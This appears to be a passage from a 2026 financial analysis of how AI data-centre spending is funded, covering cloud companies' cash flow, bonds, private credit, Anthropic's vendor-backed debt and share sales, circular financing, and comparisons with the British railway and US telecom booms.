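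Cahn's conclusion looks too strong for spending at its current level. Sustaining $1 trillion of capex a year requires $2.1 trillion in revenue, about a tenth of what the world pays for remote work. AI could earn that with partial automation, by doing two-fifths of the work at a quarter of the wages. But if capex rose to $5 trillion a year and then levelled off, the industry would eventually need more than $10 trillion in revenue, over half of all remote wages. It could hardly earn that without systems close to the ones Cahn had in mind.

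## Borrowed and invested money: where it comes from and what it costs

In mid-2026, customers' payments for generative AI covered about a third of the industry's costs. Companies make up the difference by spending profits from their other businesses, selling bonds, borrowing from private lenders, leasing equipment that a supplier has helped to finance, and selling shares. These sources differ in cost and in who loses money if AI revenue falls short.

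### The cloud giants' profits

The largest cloud companies paid for the first years of the boom mostly out of their own profits. Spending from profits doesn't need a lender's approval, and no lender can demand the money back. If the chips never earn back their cost, shareholders bear the loss through lower profits and share prices, but the companies survive.

Little of this money is now left over. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' combined free cash flow at $62.4 billion for the twelve months to September 2026, compared with $209.1 billion a year earlier. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. The twelve-month total fell by $88 billion when the third quarter of 2026 replaced the same quarter of 2025. Capex rose by about $96 billion between those two quarters, so growth in operating cash paid for very little of the increase. A European fine and Alphabet's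 large purchase of parts for chips it will sell to others made the quarter look somewhat worse than usual.

Amazon told analysts "We can fund this plan", and expects its cloud business to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Amazon can almost certainly raise the money, but that doesn't mean it can pay for the plan from its own income. If the four companies spent slightly more in the last quarter of 2025 than in the one before, their capex over the past twelve months was about $635 billion and their operations brought in roughly $700 billion. If operating cash grows 15% in 2027 and capex reaches the $1 trillion that Fitzgerald expects, the companies would need about $200 billion from outside, before paying any dividends.

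They also have less freedom to cut spending than their capex forecasts suggest. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, covering equipment, energy and other supplies, and another $152 billion of leases and similar obligations that had not yet begun. The purchase commitments alone equal more than four years of its current capex.

### Bonds and private credit

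A bond issued by Amazon is a claim on everything Amazon earns, including its retail profits. If its AI investments do poorly, Amazon's shareholders lose first, and its bondholders lose only if the whole company cannot pay its debts. Such bonds are therefore the cheapest outside money available. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank for central banks, reports that the largest US technology companies sold more than $100 billion of bonds in 2025, mostly with terms of over five years. The price of insuring their bonds against default rose, especially for the companies with lower credit ratings.

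Borrowing has since grown much faster. Companies had issued about $450 billion of AI-related bonds by early September 2026, twice as much as in all of 2025, according to a Morgan Stanley count cited in *AI 순환 거래란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026). That is a pace of about $660 billion a year.

Some of these borrowers have much weaker finances than Amazon. According to Zitron's *The AI Industry Is Losing*, the software and cloud company Oracle had $129.5 billion of debt at the end of May 2026 and negative free cash flow of $23.7 billion over the preceding year. It had also signed $260 billion of leases that had not yet started. Oracle is counting on OpenAI to buy $300 billion of compute, so its bondholders depend heavily on OpenAI's success.

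*Private credit* is lending by investment funds and insurers outside the public bond market. In an arrangement that BIS calls "shadow borrowing", a separate company (a special purpose vehicle) builds and owns a data center. A large cloud company takes a minority stake in the vehicle and promises to rent the building for years, and the vehicle borrows against that rent. Most of the debt stays off the cloud company's balance sheet, although the rent is almost as binding as a loan repayment.

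Meta, for example, owns 20% of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that should cost $41 billion. It will put in about $8 billion, and other investors the remaining $33 billion. Meta will start paying rent in 2028 and 2029. If AI disappoints, a tenant like Meta has to keep paying until its lease runs out. After that, the lenders have a claim on a building that may have no other tenant, and they could lose money unless the original tenant has guaranteed the building's value. Banks can lose too, because they provide credit lines to financing vehicles like these.

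The BIS's warnings have become stronger as the debt has grown. In January, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) judged in *Financing the AI boom* that the risks to financial stability appeared moderate, though they noted that share prices had risen far beyond what debt markets implied. By June, the BIS was comparing the possible disruption to 2008, according to The Next Web's *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (2026). In October, Eren (2026) found in *Building AI on credit* that long-term debt and off-balance-sheet deals were paying for a rising share of AI capex.

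### How Anthropic borrowed $50 billion

AI developers have short track records and few assets, so lenders are more reluctant to rely on their promises. In *vendor-backed financing*, a supplier promises to cover part of the lender's loss if the developer stops paying. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how this worked for Anthropic, which announced a $50 billion plan for American data centers in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was under $9 billion. By August 2026, Epoch AI could identify nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan.

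The larger part, $34.5 billion, pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips. A vehicle called AI XPV Platform borrows the money from lenders led by Apollo-managed funds, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the loans. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, so the equipment they could seize is always worth roughly as much as they have lent.

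| Debt | Amount | Interest rate | Supplier's backing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, class A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury bonds | Broadcom |
| Chips, class A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Broadcom |
| Chips, class B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | None |
| Lake Mariner data center | $3.2 billion | 7.75% | Google, once the lease begins |
| Four other data centers | $12.0 billion | – | Google |

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the chips sold. The A1 and A2 lenders get the proceeds, and Broadcom pays whatever they are still owed, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. Class B lenders receive only what is left after that.

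If Anthropic stopped paying after two years, the vehicle would still owe about $19 billion to classes A1 and A2 and $2.9 billion to class B, assuming it had been repaying its debt in equal yearly amounts. If the chips had lost value by a factor of 1.4 a year, they would sell for $17.6 billion, and Broadcom would pay the remaining $1.4 billion owed to classes A1 and A2. If a glut had pushed the price down to $10 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion. Class B would lose everything in both cases, so the chips give its lenders little protection, and their repayment depends mainly on Anthropic continuing to pay.

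Their 8.5% therefore gives a rough idea of how risky lenders thought Anthropic was in early 2026. For a lender who expected to lose everything in a default, class B at 8.5% would have the same expected return as a safe loan at 5.75% if the chance of default were about 2.5% a year, or about 12% over five years. Lenders usually want extra return for taking risk, so they probably thought default was less likely than that.

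Epoch AI treats the gap of 2.75 percentage points as the most that Broadcom's support could be worth to lenders, since class A2 is also repaid first. If class A1 is also at 5.75% and repayments are equal each year, the whole loan costs about $8.2 billion a year. At 8.5% throughout, it would cost $8.8 billion, only 7% more, because most of each payment returns the purchase price. Broadcom's support probably had a larger effect on how much money was available than on the yearly cost. Lenders put up $4.5 billion, or 13% of the total, without it.

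The rest of the debt, $15.2 billion, pays for five data centers with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. At each site, a project company borrows to construct the buildings, then rents them to Fluidstack, a cloud company, which supplies them to Anthropic. Google covers part of the lenders' loss if Fluidstack stops paying. In exchange for this promise at Lake Mariner, Google received rights to buy shares in the developer, TeraWulf. The promise there takes effect only when each lease begins, so until then the lenders depend on TeraWulf to finish the buildings. That helps explain why they charge 7.75% interest despite Google's backing.

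### Does a supplier's guarantee create money or move risk?

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to limit the growth of frontier compute in the near term. Investors lent to a company with little revenue, against its future income, before its revenue jumped in 2026. Broadcom, Apollo and the investment firm Blackstone now plan to use the same approach to finance more than 20 gigawatts of equipment for AI developers through 2028.

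A guarantee can increase the money available, because insurers that know little about language models can lend against Broadcom's or Google's credit. A guarantor like Google can also reduce the loss if Anthropic no longer wants a data center, since Google could use it for its own work, while an insurer would have to look for a tenant.

Still, most of the risk stays in the system and ends up with a handful of suppliers. Twenty gigawatts at the price of the first deal would cost about $690 billion. If Broadcom backed the same share as before, it would guarantee around $580 billion, though the total outstanding at any time would be lower because customers would be paying off the early deals. Broadcom has already sought $60 billion of debt to fund its chips (Dina, 2026, *'We must pay Google the difference'*). At some point, lenders would question whether it could honor such large guarantees.

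The guarantees are also most likely to fail when lenders need them. Anthropic would probably stop paying only if demand for AI had collapsed or a rival had taken its customers. If demand collapsed, Broadcom would have to honor its guarantee while selling far fewer chips, and the repossessed chips would fetch very little. Google is a safer guarantor because most of its profit comes from advertising, but its free cash flow has turned negative too.

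Nvidia has made a larger promise for OpenAI. In August 2026 it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of payments for the land, power and buildings of an Ohio data center with 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment. Nvidia will be the data center's only chip supplier. If it had to pay the full guarantee, it could absorb the loss, which is about 23% of its annualized revenue of $463 billion, but it could not absorb many more like it. Nvidia seems to have been careful about the size, since press reports in July had put its financing for OpenAI at $600 billion, according to Francis in *Is there an AI bubble?*

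Epoch AI's conclusion looks right for the next year or two, because lenders have plenty of money and several guarantors can still back more debt. The conclusion is much less reliable for the 2030s, because it would hold only if guarantors' profits grew about as fast as the debt they back.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

News reports have put Anthropic's computing commitments at between $276 billion and $901 billion. These totals cover different sets of contracts in successive versions of the prospectus.

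| Total | What it covers | Version of the prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | Expected spending with six partners over about a decade | Draft, September 2026 |
| $630 billion | All infrastructure agreements | Public filing, October |
| $441 billion | The roughly 70% of those agreements that Anthropic cannot cancel | Public filing, October |
| $276 billion | Minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft | Amended filing, early November |
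| $901 billion | All purchase and lease obligations, mostly for compute, to 2045 | Amended filing, November 10 |

The broadest total is the one to compare with long-run revenue. The $441 billion in Tully's headline better measures what Anthropic would owe if it scaled back. Its agreements with Elon Musk's xAI, for example, could bring up to $84.5 billion of capacity by 2029, but Dina counts them among the easier ones to exit. The cloud contracts are much firmer. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists minimums of $121.3 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft, which Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the capacity. Google's minimum was $111.1 billion in the September draft.

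Anthropic pays only as its suppliers deliver, so the timing of the payments matters more than their total. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that the payments rose slightly in the latest filing, to $70.7 billion for the year to September 2027 and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. The $70.7 billion is 1.8 times Anthropic's current annual rate of spending on compute. Payments then average about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030, and only $30 billion a year from 2031 to 2045. The contracts signed so far therefore commit Anthropic to rapid growth in compute spending through 2030 but don't require any further growth after that.

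Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company plans for a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects, so that it can still pay if demand falls short. A rough calculation from its accounts suggests that it could just about meet its commitments through 2030 with no growth at all, though it would use up its savings and borrow heavily. If revenue stayed at October's rate of $81 billion a year until the end of 2030, and 67 cents of each dollar went to compute, Anthropic could pay $231 billion of the $451.6 billion in commitments from revenue and would have to find the other $221 billion. It had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit in September, and then raised up to $81.3 billion by selling shares in November.

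That is considerably safer than comparing $901 billion with a year's revenue suggests. It would no longer hold if revenue fell, which is a risk because two customers provided nearly a quarter of revenue in 2025, according to Dina. Anthropic also has to sign more contracts to keep its compute growing, and each one reduces the margin.

### Selling shares

Selling shares is the safest way for a company to raise money, because it doesn't have to repay shareholders. They take the first loss if the company fails, and in return they own part of whatever it earns. Existing owners give up part of the company, and the higher its valuation, the less they give up to raise a given amount.

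| Anthropic share sale | Amount raised | Valuation | Part of the company sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | 7.1% |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | 7.9% |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | 6.7% |
| November 2026 | $81.3 billion | about $1.5 trillion | 5.5% |

The 2025 and February figures come from AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* and the May figures from Your AI Reference (2026). The November sale, Anthropic's stock market debut, was the largest in history. Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that the shares sold at $83 and opened at $111.50, valuing the company at close to $2 trillion. Part of the $81.3 billion went to existing stockholders who were also selling shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company would not receive the proceeds from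 their shares.

Anthropic raised six times as much in November 2026 as it had 14 months earlier, while selling a smaller share of the company. It can keep raising more for a smaller share only while its valuation keeps rising. If it needed another $81 billion after its value had fallen back to $380 billion, it would have to sell 21% of the company. It would then give up the most ownership per dollar raised when revenue had disappointed and it needed cash.

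The debut went better than many investors had expected. In October Almazora quoted an analyst who described the market as "far more challenging than the summer", and in early November investors were discussing a valuation of $1.2–1.3 trillion. The debut shows that investors were still eager to buy shares in the leading AI developer, after months in which rising interest rates had made them more cautious about AI debt.

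OpenAI, which is further from covering its costs, depends more on new investors. In March 2026 it raised $122 billion by selling about 14% of the company at a valuation of $852 billion. Its adjusted loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion. At that rate, the $122 billion would last less than three years. In November it was raising money again at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, lower than it had sought, according to Francis.

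The Japanese investment company SoftBank bought some of its OpenAI shares with borrowed money. On October 1 it sent OpenAI the last $10 billion it had promised, using money from bonds it had sold in September, according to Lee. SoftBank, not OpenAI, owes the interest on those bonds, and it would still have to repay the bondholders if OpenAI's shares fell in value.

### Suppliers that fund their own customers

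SoftBank's $10 billion is also an example of *circular financing*, in which a supplier invests in a customer that then buys its products. OpenAI spends some of its investors' money on rent for the Ohio data center, which a SoftBank affiliate is developing, and some on chips from Nvidia. Nvidia owns shares in OpenAI and guarantees payments for the site.

This worries people because it can make demand look stronger than it is. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it all on chips that cost $3 billion to make. The chipmaker gets its cash back and reports $10 billion of sales and $7 billion of gross profit, although no outside customer has paid for anything. If the developer then sells $15 billion of services to the public, the investment was sensible. If the developer fails, the chipmaker has traded chips for worthless shares, and its earlier profits overstated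 demand. The loss is larger during a shortage, when the chipmaker could have sold the chips to someone else for $10 billion in cash.

In Bulletin 137, which Lee summarizes, BIS measured how common this is across 972 investments involving 1,246 AI companies. Between 2021 and 2025, AI companies received 55.2% of their investment from other AI companies. By value, 46.4% of the investment between AI companies was between a supplier and its customer. By number of deals, the share was only 16.1%, so a few very large deals account for most of the overlap. Multiplying 55.2% by 46.4% suggests that about a quarter of all the money invested in AI companies was circular in the strict sense.

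The International Monetary Fund (IMF) examined the biggest deals and found 14 in which about $650 billion of circular funding supported $1.4 trillion of orders, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI sector wipeout risks global financial contagion, IMF report warns*. Even if the customers spent all of that funding on the orders, they would still need another $750 billion, more than half the total, from their own revenue or new investors.

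The suppliers' stakes are growing quickly. Nvidia's holdings in other companies rose from $35.1 billion in January 2026 to $93.9 billion in July, partly because it bought more and presumably also because prices rose. Almazora reports that Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, while Google has committed up to $40 billion. Amazon also offers Anthropic a credit facility that becomes available in stages as Amazon delivers compute, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Even if Amazon and Google invested everything they have promised, the total of about $73 billion would cover less than a third of Anthropic's $231 billion of minimum payments to the two companies.

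Zitron, the harshest critic of these deals, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic are effectively subsidiaries of the cloud giants, which pay for the two companies' computing and then count it as demand. Zitron calculates that the two account for at least half of the cloud giants' backlog of signed orders, or about $748 billion, and that OpenAI provided around 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue in one quarter of 2025. Zitron sees almost no large-scale buyers of AI compute apart from a few companies that the cloud giants own or subsidize.

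The concentration is a good reason to distrust order backlogs as evidence of demand. The claim that the developers can pay only with their suppliers' money no longer fits Anthropic, whose revenue was already well above its compute bill when Zitron wrote in June. It still fits OpenAI, whose compute bill this year exceeds its revenue.

One of Zitron's comparisons also overstates the problem. He compares one month of Microsoft's AI revenue, $3.1 billion, with a full quarter of its capex, $31.9 billion, and finds that the revenue is less than a tenth of the capex. A full quarter of AI revenue is 29% of that capex.

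Defenders of circular deals usually argue that today's AI companies sell things people use. Paulo Carvao of the Harvard Kennedy School, quoted in an Asia Times essay by the economics writer Noah Smith, agrees that these companies have real products and customers but says their spending still outpaces their income. He recalls that startups in the late 1990s bought each other's advertising to make their growth look faster. A closer precedent may be the telecom boom of the same years, when equipment makers lent phone companies the money to buy their equipment. Many of those phone companies also had real customers, but too few to repay the loans.

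Circular deals also spread losses. If OpenAI failed, Nvidia would lose sales and have to pay on its guarantee at the same time as its OpenAI shares lost value. *The AI investment race*, a BIS working paper, models companies competing for a few dominant positions. In the model, each company commits money early to get ahead of the others, so together they invest too much. Debt and circular financing make a bust more likely, and a larger boom leads to a deeper bust. The result depends on the assumption that only a few companies can win, which seems plausible for AI developers but less so for cloud companies, several of which have been profitable at the same time for years.

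Outsiders have trouble judging how far this has gone. The BIS warned in June that companies often disclose the terms poorly and might pledge the same asset to more than one lender, according to Quartz (2026). The European Central Bank's November *Financial Stability Review* (2026) also says that circular financing makes it hard to tell how much underlying demand there is. Sales to customers that have no financial ties to their suppliers are the best available check on that demand.

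### How much lenders could supply each year

The world produces more than $110 trillion a year and saves about a quarter of it, or close to $30 trillion. Spending on AI chips and data centers, at almost $1 trillion a year, uses 3% to 4% of those savings. Most of the rest already goes to other uses, such as building homes, replacing worn-out factories and covering government deficits.

Corporate lending is a tighter limit. Companies around the world owe roughly $35 trillion in bonds, and private credit funds have lent about $2 trillion more. If both grow by 5% a year, about in line with the economy, lenders supply close to $2 trillion of new money annually, on top of refinancing old loans. AI-related borrowers issue $660 billion of bonds a year and had little old debt to refinance, so their bonds may already account for a third of that new money.

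Lenders could raise the total by moving money out of government bonds or shares, but they also limit how much they lend to any one company or industry. An insurer that will put at most 3% of its portfolio into one borrower has to stop there even if the interest rate is attractive. If AI companies could take half of all new corporate lending, an extraordinary share for one industry, they would get about $1 trillion a year.

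Adding the roughly $800 billion of operating cash that the cloud giants might have in 2027 gives $1.8 trillion. The $800 billion already includes some of the money AI developers raise by selling shares, because they spend much of it on cloud services. If spending on AI chips and data centers kept growing 70% a year, it would reach about $1.7 trillion in 2027 and $2.9 trillion in 2028. On these rough numbers, investors and lenders could pay for one more year of growth at the current pace. Keeping that pace in 2028 would require about $1 trillion more, which would have to come mainly from AI revenue or from lenders willing to make AI their largest corporate borrower by far.

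## How long investors will wait for returns

Investors who could afford another year of data centers may still decide not to pay for it. Their patience is the loss and delay they will accept before they stop adding money, whereas their ability to pay depends on their profits, savings and lending limits. In October 2026, 金融界 carried a report with examples of both, based on interviews with more than 30 people involved in data center loans. A large European bank was running out of ability to pay because it had nearly reached the most it could lend to the technology industry. The investment firm KKR had plenty of money but was avoiding data centers in remote places because it worried that they would be hard to reuse once their leases ended.

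Delay costs investors money even if the income eventually arrives. If $1 trillion of equipment sat idle for two years, investors would need $319 billion a year over the next five years to earn a 10% annual return, compared with $264 billion without the delay. By the time the equipment started earning, customers could buy new chips that did the same work for about half the price.

### Tenfold steps and longer waits

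In 2025 Epoch AI argued that compute growth would soon slow because investors would want to see returns before investing more. Nobody knows how much a far larger computing system would earn. The economic model GATE implied that the world should invest $25 trillion in AI immediately, which Epoch AI considered dubious. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. A thousandfold expansion would cost at least a thousand times as much, so a mistake about its returns would be ruinous. Epoch AI expected investors to expand compute about tenfold at a time and check what each expansion earned before paying for the next.

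Each check takes longer than the one before because larger expansions have longer *lead times*. The lead time is the time from the decision to invest until customers can use the resulting model.

| What the developer has to do | Its investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | about 0 years |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 years |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
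| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Have a chip factory upgraded | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Have an advanced chip factory built | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Upgrading a factory takes two years mostly because ASML, which makes most of the equipment, needs 12 to 18 months to deliver it. A new factory takes about three years to build, and permits can delay it further. Epoch AI concluded that lead times grow by about a year with every tenfold increase in compute.

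It then applied this to OpenAI, which had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2 times a year. At that rate, OpenAI would reach a trillion dollars' worth in

ln (1,000 ÷ 15) ÷ ln 2.2 ≈ 5.3 years,

or around 2030. Epoch AI estimated that longer lead times would delay this to around 2035.

A five-year delay seems too long if lead times grow by a year with each tenfold increase, which was Epoch AI's main estimate. Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes 1.8 tenfold increases. If the first takes one extra year and a full second one would take two, the total delay is about 2.6 years, which gives a date of 2033. Epoch AI also thought that lead times might grow by only four months per tenfold increase "instead of 8 months", which would make the total delay less than a year.

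Epoch AI expected compute scaling to slow, but was less sure by how much. It gave other reasons the slowdown might be smaller or come later. Investors might learn to predict returns from benchmarks, without waiting for a finished product. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money, and a government could speed up construction. xAI built its Colossus data center in 122 days, when similar projects usually took one to two years. Developers could also keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training runs a larger share of existing chips.

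Since then, compute spending has sped up. OpenAI was spending about $13 billion a year on compute in mid-2025 and planned to spend $50 billion in 2026. The estimates of building times have held up fairly well, since a gigawatt-scale data center still takes about two years to build. But the record for computing power at a single site has been doubling every seven months, growing tenfold in just under two years, so companies must be starting the next tenfold expansion before the last one has earned anything. They do get some early evidence about returns, because large sites open one building at a time and developers can see every month what customers pay for the chips already running.

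Long lead times have also caused trouble when projects run late. In September 2026 Oracle sought to postpone payments on a delayed data center in New Mexico, citing events outside its control. According to 金融界, some contracts let the customer leave if a project runs more than three months late, and others allow it after 180 days. If the customer leaves, lenders have a building without a tenant, however strong demand was when they made the loan. The longest lead times in the table are still to come, because no developer yet uses $300 billion worth of compute.

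### Lenders and shareholders in 2026

Lenders became choosier in the second half of 2026 but kept lending. Reuters' *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026) reported in September that investors in highly rated bonds were bidding eagerly for debt from banks and industrial companies, while Alphabet had to offer a large discount to complete a sale in August. Fund managers worried about how much of the cloud giants' debt they already owned and how much more was coming, though they did not expect the companies to default. Goldman Sachs expected the largest cloud companies to issue $420 billion of debt in 2027, 60% more than in 2026.

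The technology industry borrowed about $500 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from almost nothing in 2024, according to *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* (2026), an AFP story in The Straits Times. Less than half of that came from bonds sold by the largest companies. In *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, Brill (2026) lists about $229 billion of debt issued during the year by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, and none by Microsoft.

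By October, borrowing had become much more expensive.

| Yearly yield | Earlier | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US government bonds, ten years | – | above 5.3% |
| Highly rated technology companies, average | about 4.6%, a year before | about 6% |
| Top-rated data center bonds | under 5%, early 2026 | nearly 7% |
| CoreWeave bond, five years | 10%, July | 15% |

Interest rates had risen for everyone. The government's borrowing cost was the highest since 2002, mainly because war with Iran and expensive energy had pushed up inflation. AFP's sources thought AI borrowing had also contributed. Highly rated technology companies paid roughly one percentage point more than the government, so lenders still trusted them. Lenders had far less trust in CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips and has much weaker finances. At least 18 data center financings in the riskier part of the debt market had yields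 of 10% or more.

Higher rates raise the capital charge more for buildings than for chips. If the required return rises from 5% to 7%, the charge rises by 6% on chips that last five years and by 18% on a building that lasts 20. Neither increase would stop a profitable project, so being refused a loan is a greater risk to borrowers than paying a higher rate.

Lenders can protect themselves with *credit default swaps*, which pay out if a borrower defaults. Reuters' *Why are credit default swaps unnerving AI investors?* (2026) reported on October 15 that the cost of this protection on US technology debt had reached a record, although none of the companies had defaulted or signaled that it might. A press report quoted in Econbrowser's *Insurance for AI Hyperscaler Debt, et al* (2026) said that swap prices implied a chance of over 60% that CoreWeave would default within five years, or about 17%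 a year. The true chance is probably lower, because sellers charge extra for taking the risk, and banks that have already lent a lot will pay it to reduce their exposure.

Shareholders were more willing to wait. Anthropic raised a record sum in its November listing, and its shares ended the first day at just over $97, 17% above the offer price, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. US share indexes hit seven-month lows the same day.

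In January, Aldasoro and colleagues noted that private lenders charged AI companies almost the same interest rates as other borrowers, while share prices implied extraordinary growth. They inferred that either lenders were underestimating the risk or shareholders were overestimating the profits. The rise in yields since then suggests that lenders were underestimating the risk. But lenders and shareholders can value the same gamble differently and both be right. Suppose a project has a one-in-four chance of returning $8 for each dollar invested and otherwise returns nothing. Shareholders can expect $2 on average. A lender charging 10% interest gets $1.10 if the project succeeds and nothing if it fails, or about 28 cents on average. Shareholders can therefore be willing to wait years in the hope of an enormous success, even when no lender would finance the project.

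Brill, who manages bonds at the investment firm Invesco and may own some of this debt, was fairly reassuring. The largest cloud companies' debt had grown by $365 billion since the end of 2024, but their yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation had grown by $323 billion. Those earnings exclude the depreciation of chips, one of the companies' largest costs. Brill expected their combined free cash flow to fall to about −$200 billion in 2027 and turn positive by 2029, as capex growth slowed. A lender with that forecast is accepting a few years of unusually heavy spending. If capex kept growing 70% a year, the cash shortfall would probably widen, and lending in 2026 is weak evidence that lenders would finance it.

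### British railways in the 1840s

Britain's railway boom shows what can happen when investors stay patient for too long. Odlyzko (2010) assembled yearly figures on the boom in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*.

| Year | Railway investment | Share of GDP | Miles in service | Railway revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | £5.0 million | 1.0% | 2,148 | £5.0 million |
| 1845 | £13.1 million | 2.4% | 2,441 | £6.1 million |
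| 1846 | £30.0 million | 5.2% | 3,036 | £7.5 million |
| 1847 | £43.9 million | 7.3% | 3,945 | £8.4 million |
| 1848 | £33.1 million | 5.7% | 5,345 | £9.8 million |
| 1850 | £13.1 million | 2.5% | 6,621 | £12.7 million |
| 1852 | £9.7 million | 1.7% | 7,336 | £15.0 million |

Railway shares peaked in the summer of 1845 and had lost 64% of their value by the end of 1849, according to *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012). Investment kept rising for two years after share prices peaked. Companies had already spent so much that they chose to finish their lines and earn a little rather than abandon them and earn nothing. By 1852 investment had fallen 78% from its peak, but Britain had three times as much railway as in 1845.

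Customers used the new railway lines, and total revenue tripled between 1844 and 1852. But promoters had promised investors that the lines would cost about £20,000 a mile and bring in £2,000 a mile each year, or 10% of the cost before running expenses. The lines actually cost £30,000–40,000 a mile and mostly brought in £1,000–1,500, or 2.5–5%. In 1855 *The Economist* called railways an honor to the age but wrote that "commercially, they are great failures".

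Railway investors in the 1840s had good reason to be patient. Share prices had also fallen after the boom of the 1830s, but the lines turned out to be profitable, and people who kept their shares did well. That experience made it easy for investors to dismiss the warnings of the 1840s. A fall in AI share prices would likewise be poor evidence, by itself, that building the data centers was a mistake.

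### US telecoms from 1996 to 2002

US telecom companies built long-distance fiber networks after new technology and a 1996 law opened the industry to competition. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the boom from 1997 and the bust from 2000, and notes that market forecasts were highly inaccurate. The boom was part of a wider rise in spending on information technology, which Aldasoro and colleagues put at about 2% of GDP. US companies' spending on computers, communications equipment and software then fell almost 17% in 2001.

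Deseret News reported in June 2001 that only 5% of the fiber in the ground was active, and that local connections to homes and offices were in short supply while long-distance lines were not. An equipment maker quoted in Lightwave's *Is too much fiber not enough?* objected to such figures. Merrill Lynch had estimated that networks used an average of 3% of their active capacity in 2001 and 10.7% in 2002, but traffic at busy times is well above the average. Even so, the Richmond Fed described a buyer's market for long-distance capacity. Low prices helped internet companies but badly hurt the investors who had paid for the capacity.

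### How the AI boom compares

The economist Jason Furman estimated in November 2026 that US spending on data centers and the equipment inside them was about 2.5% of GDP, or roughly $840 billion a year. Furman writes in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that this already exceeded the telecom boom. It is about a third of the share of GDP spent on railways in 1847. Only 1.3% of GDP was above the 2015–2022 trend, so part of the 2.5% is spending that companies would have done anyway.

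Forecast AI investment over the whole boom is closer in scale to railway investment. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) describes a paper by Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that projects $10.3 trillion of US investment from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63% of GDP a year. Over eight years that adds up to 29% of one year's output. British railway investment from 1845 to 1850 came to about 28% of a year's output on Odlyzko's yearly figures, though Odlyzko elsewhere gives 15–20% for the boom.

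In June 2026, customers' payments for generative AI were running at roughly 18% of spending on AI chips and data centers. In 1847, railway revenue was 19% of that year's railway investment. People who think AI is safer often point out that its customers already pay, but this was also true of the railways. AI revenue is growing much faster, however. Railway revenue grew 12% in 1847, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic more than quadrupled their combined revenue run rate in the first ten months of 2026.

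AI also needs that growth more because its equipment ages quickly. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* notes that American railroad track laid in the 1880s was still economically useful in the 1920s, and that locomotives and carriages lasted 20 to 40 years. At a 10% return, an asset that lasts 40 years has to earn about 10 cents a year per dollar invested, before running costs, while a chip that lasts five years has to earn about 26 cents.

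The short life of AI chips also makes waiting less useful. British railways' revenue per mile fell 27% between 1845 and 1848 and did not regain its 1845 level until 1856, but the track was still usable by then. If chip price-performance improves by a factor of 1.4 each year, a chip bought today will be worth about 2% of its price after the same 11 years. AI investors whose customers arrive late will have to buy new chips to serve them.

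### Reasons to go on despite poor returns

Companies may keep investing at a loss because stopping would cost them more. Suppose a search company can spend $300 billion on AI and earn back only $250 billion. If it doesn't invest, rivals will take customers worth $100 billion. Investing and losing $50 billion is then the better choice, and every rival with a business to defend may reason the same way.

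The telecom boom gives this idea mixed support. *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* (Hogendorn, 2004) found signs that companies expanded to discourage rivals, but mainly by swapping and leasing capacity on one another's lines. It concluded that companies had not built too many physical networks. Companies' announcements can therefore make a race to build look larger than it is, especially when several companies count the same capacity.

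Competition also puts much less pressure on lenders than on companies. Google may feel that it cannot leave AI to others, but a bond fund can buy an insurance company's debt instead, and in September 2026 many were doing so. Competition was enough to sustain spending while the cloud giants paid from their own profits, but it is less able to do so now that they need outside money.

The hope of an enormous profit can also keep investors patient. In the discussion *bubbel trubbel* (Krugman, 2026), Furman said that even a small probability of Anthropic "taking over everything in the world" could justify its valuation. He also recalled calling Tesla a bubble in 2017; its shares have since risen about 2,000%. Investors who reason like this can ignore several bad years, because a bad year barely changes a small chance of an enormous profit. They could stay patient well into the 2030s, but they would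 mostly finance companies by buying new shares. Furman also noted that customers can easily switch between AI models, which makes any one company less likely to hold on to such a profit.

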